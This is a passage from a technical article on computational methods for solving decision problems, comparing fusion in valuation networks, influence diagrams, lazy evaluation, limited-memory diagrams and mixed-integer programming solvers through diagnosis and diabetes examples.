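| Diabetes, valuations | 11 | 28 | 0 | 4 | 43 |
| Diabetes, tree or influence diagram | 17 | 38 | 12 | 4 | 71 |
| Medical diagnosis, fusion | 9 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 31 |
| Medical diagnosis, influence diagram | 13 | 26 | 8 | 2 | 49 |
| Medical diagnosis, tree | 23 | 42 | 12 | 2 | 79 |

Two of these totals are higher than they need to be. For diabetes, we get 38 multiplications only if we calculate each of the eight joint probabilities of disease and symptoms from scratch, with two multiplications each. In his count for valuations, Shenoy reuses the products of ρ and μ, which takes 12 multiplications instead of 16. Doing the same for the other methods reduces their total from 71 to 67.

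The tree for the medical problem has four sub-trees that each appear twice. In his 2009 article, Shenoy evaluates each once, which reduces the total to 59 operations. Ten of those arise because the analyst prepares the tree's probabilities from the full joint table. Preparing them locally, as an influence diagram does, would leave 49, since the remaining steps are the same in both methods.

### Where the extra operations come from

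The extra operations keep the influence diagram's tables conditional after each deletion. To remove the disease *D* from the medical problem, we first reverse the arrow from *D* to the pathological state *P*, which takes four multiplications, two additions and four divisions. Reversing the arrow from *P* to the symptom *S* takes the same number of each. Of these 20 operations, fusion does only the four multiplications that give ρ ⊗ ν, so the influence diagram does 16 more. The other two of its 18 extra operations are multiplications at the end that weight the results by the probabilities of the symptom.

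The divisions achieve nothing for the final answer, because later multiplications cancel them. Take a treated patient with both the pathological state and the symptom. Fusion multiplies 1.61, the entry left after removing *D*, by 0.7, the probability of the symptom. The influence diagram divides 1.61 by 0.215, the probability of the pathological state. It multiplies the result by the probability of that state given the symptom, and then by 0.3075, the probability of the symptom:

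(1.61 / 0.215) × (0.215 × 0.7 / 0.3075) × 0.3075 = 1.61 × 0.7 = 1.127.

The intermediate results are meaningful in themselves. For example, 1.61 / 0.215, or about 7.49, is the expected utility of treating a patient known to have the pathological state. A physician may find 7.49 easier to interpret than 1.61, but doesn't need it to choose the best act.

### What two small problems can show

We can extend the diabetes count to *n* symptoms. If each symptom has two values and depends only on the disease, the number of operations is

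12 × 2ⁿ − 5 for valuations, and

20 × 2ⁿ − 13 for an influence diagram.

With two symptoms this gives 43 and 67, and with ten it gives 12,283 and 20,467. The saving approaches 40%, but each extra symptom roughly doubles both totals. *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (Shachter and Ndilikilikesha 2013, originally from 1993) reaches the same general conclusion, that avoiding the divisions and keeping fewer tables improves the speed by a constant factor but leaves the order of complexity unchanged.

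The largest reductions in work come from local computation, which influence diagrams also use. In the chain with 29 relays, valuation-based systems and influence diagrams can both work with small tables throughout. Preparing a decision tree by brute force would start from 2³⁰ joint probabilities, or about a billion.

Shenoy's two examples are also favourable to fusion in some respects. Each has a single utility table, so fusion needs no division, and both are symmetric. In the asymmetric Reactor problem, the valuation network needed more operations than the tree or the influence diagram. The counts also give a division the same weight as an addition and leave out the time a program spends choosing an order and organising its tables. They show that the older methods did unnecessary work, but they don't predict how fast a program will run on a large problem.

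### Influence diagrams without the unneeded divisions

Pierre Ndilikilikesha removed the divisions from the method for solving influence diagrams in a 1991 working paper from Shenoy's business school, and published the new method in 1994. A potential influence diagram has the same arrows as an ordinary one, but its tables need not be conditional probabilities, as long as they are non-negative and have the right product. When we reverse an arrow, we store the product of the two tables at one node and the number 1 at the other.

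In the medical problem, removing *D* this way multiplies ρ and ν into the utility table and leaves a 1 at *P*. This is the same arithmetic as fusion, so the total is again 31. Jensen and colleagues consider the two methods equally efficient. The analyst can still draw the original influence diagram for an expert and convert the tables back to conditional probabilities when needed. However, a potential influence diagram shows less about conditional independence than an ordinary one.

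Jensen and colleagues' method, published in 1994, converts the influence diagram into a strong junction tree, a join tree arranged so that passing messages towards the root removes the variables in a permitted order. Their example has four decisions and twelve random variables. If each had two values, the joint table would have 65,536 rows, but the largest node in the tree, with five variables, would have 32. When utilities are sums, the method still needs some divisions.

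In the 1999 paper *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, Madsen and Jensen (2013) found that most of the remaining work could also be avoided. The junction tree method multiplies all the probability tables at a node before it starts. Lazy evaluation keeps them separate, which cuts the number of operations on Jensen and colleagues' example from 575 to 161, with no divisions. The 575 excludes the initial multiplications.

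Lazy evaluation removes a variable in essentially the same way as fusion, so its extra saving comes from recognising when a calculation is unnecessary. Madsen and Jensen illustrate this with a problem that has two random variables, *X* and *Y*, and one decision, made after *X* is observed. One utility table depends on *X*, and the other depends on *Y* and the decision. Shenoy's modified fusion step divides the joint probabilities by the probabilities of *X* so that it can leave the first utility table until later. Lazy evaluation avoids this division by multiplying that table by the probabilities of *X*. The modified fusion method takes 25 operations in total, and lazy evaluation takes 21.

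Fusion therefore no longer needs less arithmetic than the best methods for influence diagrams, and sometimes needs slightly more. Its remaining advantages are that an analyst can enter any factors of the joint distribution without converting them into conditional probabilities, and can leave the order of two decisions open. The same procedure also works for optimisation and for belief functions.

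Influence diagrams, in turn, have an advantage over valuation networks because their arrows identify the conditional probabilities. If the intern never checked for glucose, a program using lazy evaluation on an influence diagram could drop ν immediately, while a program using a valuation network without Shenoy's arrowheads would first have to add up ν's entries.

### Many symptoms of one disease

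Local computation saves little if one hidden disease, *D*, causes many symptoms and the intern sees them all before acting. As in the problem with two symptoms, we have to remove *D* first, which combines *D*, all *n* symptoms and the treatment in one table with 2ⁿ⁺² rows. If we could remove the variables in any order, we could remove each symptom from its own table of four rows.

We can measure this effect by the width of an order, which is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we remove it. The largest table has width + 1 variables. The treewidth of a problem is the smallest width of any order, permitted or not.

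| Problem | Smallest width, any order | Smallest width, permitted order | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 8 rows |
| Chain with 29 relays | 1 | 2 | 8 rows |
| Diabetes, 2 symptoms | 1 | 3 | 16 rows |
| Diabetes, 30 symptoms | 1 | 31 | About 4.3 billion rows |

The precedence constraints add nothing to the width in the medical problem and only 1 in the chain, but they add *n* in the problem with *n* symptoms. The last column gives the largest table for the best permitted order.

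The full strategy has 2ⁿ entries, and fusion's largest table is only four times as long, so no other exact method that writes out the strategy can do much better.

However, we don't always need to write out the whole strategy. In the diabetes problem, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of diabetes exceeds 1/3, or equivalently when the odds exceed 1/2. The initial odds are 1/9. Each symptom multiplies the odds by its probability with diabetes divided by its probability without it, so the intern should treat if the product of these ratios exceeds 4.5. Glucose has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which is enough on its own to justify treatment, while a blue toe has a ratio of about 2.3.

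With 30 symptoms, this rule needs 60 ratios, two for each symptom, and applying it to a patient takes about 30 multiplications. Calculating its exact expected utility in advance can still mean summing over about a billion symptom patterns, but we can estimate it by simulating patients, applying the rule to each and averaging the resulting utilities. Since the utilities lie between 0 and 10, the standard error with 10,000 simulated patients is at most 0.05, however many symptoms there are.

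A symptom with many possible causes presents a different difficulty, because its probability table must cover every combination of those causes. If each cause contributes to the symptom independently of the others, we can split the table into smaller ones. Madsen and Jensen show how lazy evaluation can use these smaller tables to make the computational cost grow linearly with the number of causes instead of exponentially.

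### Dropping perfect recall

Another way to shorten a strategy is to restrict what each decision can depend on. Suppose a patient with a hidden illness makes ten visits. At each visit, a test is positive or negative and the doctor decides whether to treat. With perfect recall, the rule for the tenth visit must specify an act for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 test histories, and there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ strategies. If each decision depends only on the latest test, each rule specifies only two acts, and the number of strategies falls to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

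Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced limited-memory influence diagrams for such problems in 2001. The arrows into a decision show everything the decision maker knows at that point, and nothing carries over automatically from earlier decisions. The diagrams can also represent a team whose members don't share information, such as the day intern and the night intern.

Decision problems without perfect recall have fewer strategies than the same problems with it, but finding the best one can be harder, because the best rule for each decision may depend on the rules for all the others. With perfect recall, we can solve the last decision first, because its best act for each history doesn't depend on the rules used for earlier decisions.

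Lauritzen and Nilsson's method starts with any strategy and improves one decision's rule at a time, keeping the others fixed, until no single change helps. The resulting strategy may not be the best one. Suppose two colleagues who can't communicate each choose to go to the office or the café. Meeting at the office has utility 10, meeting at the café has utility 5, and missing each other has utility 0. If the initial strategy has both choosing the café, changing either choice alone reduces the utility from 5 to 0, so the method stops at 5 although 10 is possible.

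*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) relates this difficulty to geometry. It describes the "soluble" diagrams as those with a suitable junction tree for which the achievable probability tables always form a convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. The set for the two colleagues isn't convex. An even mixture of "both at the office" and "both at the café" would have them always meet, half the time at each place, which they can't arrange without a shared signal.

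### How hard the limited-memory problem is

Mauá and colleagues use a game to show that a hard problem can look simple. Players in separate rooms each decide whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without seeing the urn or knowing what the others have done. They win if the urn ends up empty. The urn holds at most two balls. Trying to add a ball to a full urn does nothing, and trying to remove one from an empty urn puts two balls in.

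With these rules, four players can always win by choosing add, add, remove, remove in turn, because the two additions fill the urn whatever it held at the start. But if each choice changes the number of balls with arbitrary probabilities, as a general diagram of the same shape allows, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, even though the treewidth is only 2. Mauá and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

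The expected utility of a given strategy is still easy to compute when the treewidth is small. Finding the best strategy is hard because there are many strategies and their parts interact.

Mauá and colleagues provide a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for influence diagrams in which the treewidth and the number of values per variable both have fixed limits. The user chooses an acceptable error, such as 1%, and the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with one divided by the error. If variables can have any number of values, there is probably no efficient algorithm that guarantees an answer within a fixed factor of the best, even for diagrams of low treewidth. According to *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012), splitting the utility function into more terms doesn't affect the asymptotic complexity when the treewidth is bounded.

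Upper and lower bounds can also show how good an approximate answer is. The expected utility of any strategy is a lower bound on the best expected utility, and the best expected utility with extra information is an upper bound, as in the maze problem. In the diabetes problem, treating only patients with glucose gives 9.855 and knowing the disease would give 10, so no strategy based on the symptoms can beat this glucose rule by more than 0.145.

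### Solvers in 2026

*An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes the default methods of two widely used programs. GeNIe calculates the expected utility of every feasible strategy but assumes perfect recall. Hugin uses Lauritzen and Nilsson's method, which works without perfect recall but may miss the best strategy.

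Recent exact methods translate the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for these programs have improved greatly, and the translation doesn't require perfect recall.

In one such translation, Decision Programming, the diabetes problem has eight variables that record the strategy, one for each act under each symptom pattern. Each is 1 if the strategy chooses that act for that pattern and 0 otherwise, so the two variables for a pattern must add up to 1. Another 16 variables show which rows of the joint table can occur under the strategy. The objective is the sum of probability times utility over those rows. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) improved the formulation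 and added a heuristic that gives the solver a good starting strategy.

Decision Programming loses much of the benefit of local computation because it needs a variable for every possible row of the joint table. With 31 two-valued variables in the problem and no impossible rows, it would need over two billion. Rooted junction trees avoid this by using smaller tables, as fusion does. According to Terho and colleagues, rooted junction trees work remarkably well on problems that repeat a structure over time, such as monitoring a hidden illness from visit to visit. They become inefficient when the treewidth is large or the variables have many values.

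In January 2026, Terho and colleagues published a mixed-integer formulation for problems with many random variables, large numbers of values and few decisions. In their experiments, it was much more efficient than earlier mixed-integer formulations on these problems, especially those without a repeating structure.

These programs can also optimise objectives other than expected utility. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (2024) adds constraints on the probability of bad outcomes, as well as a measure called conditional value-at-risk, which is the average utility of the worst outcomes. In the diabetes problem, the glucose rule has the highest expected utility, but it leaves 1% of patients with untreated diabetes, at a utility of 0. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, the glucose rule therefore scores 0, while treating everyone scores 5. Over the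 worst 5%, the scores are 7.1 and 5, so the glucose rule is better.

Fusion can't optimise this measure by choosing the best act separately for each symptom pattern, as it usually does. That works for expected utility because expected utility is a sum of separate contributions, but which patients fall into the worst 1% depends on the acts chosen for all the patterns together.

Continuous quantities, such as a glucose level, are still a problem for exact methods. The standard approach is to divide them into ranges, but finer ranges soon make the tables large. A table on four variables has 625 rows if each variable is divided into five ranges, and 160,000 if each is divided into twenty. Terho and colleagues warn that analysts using rooted junction trees may have to choose coarser ranges than they would like, which can make the recommended decisions less accurate. Alternatives include random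 sampling and approximating the distributions with functions that are easy to integrate, but these usually give only approximate solutions.
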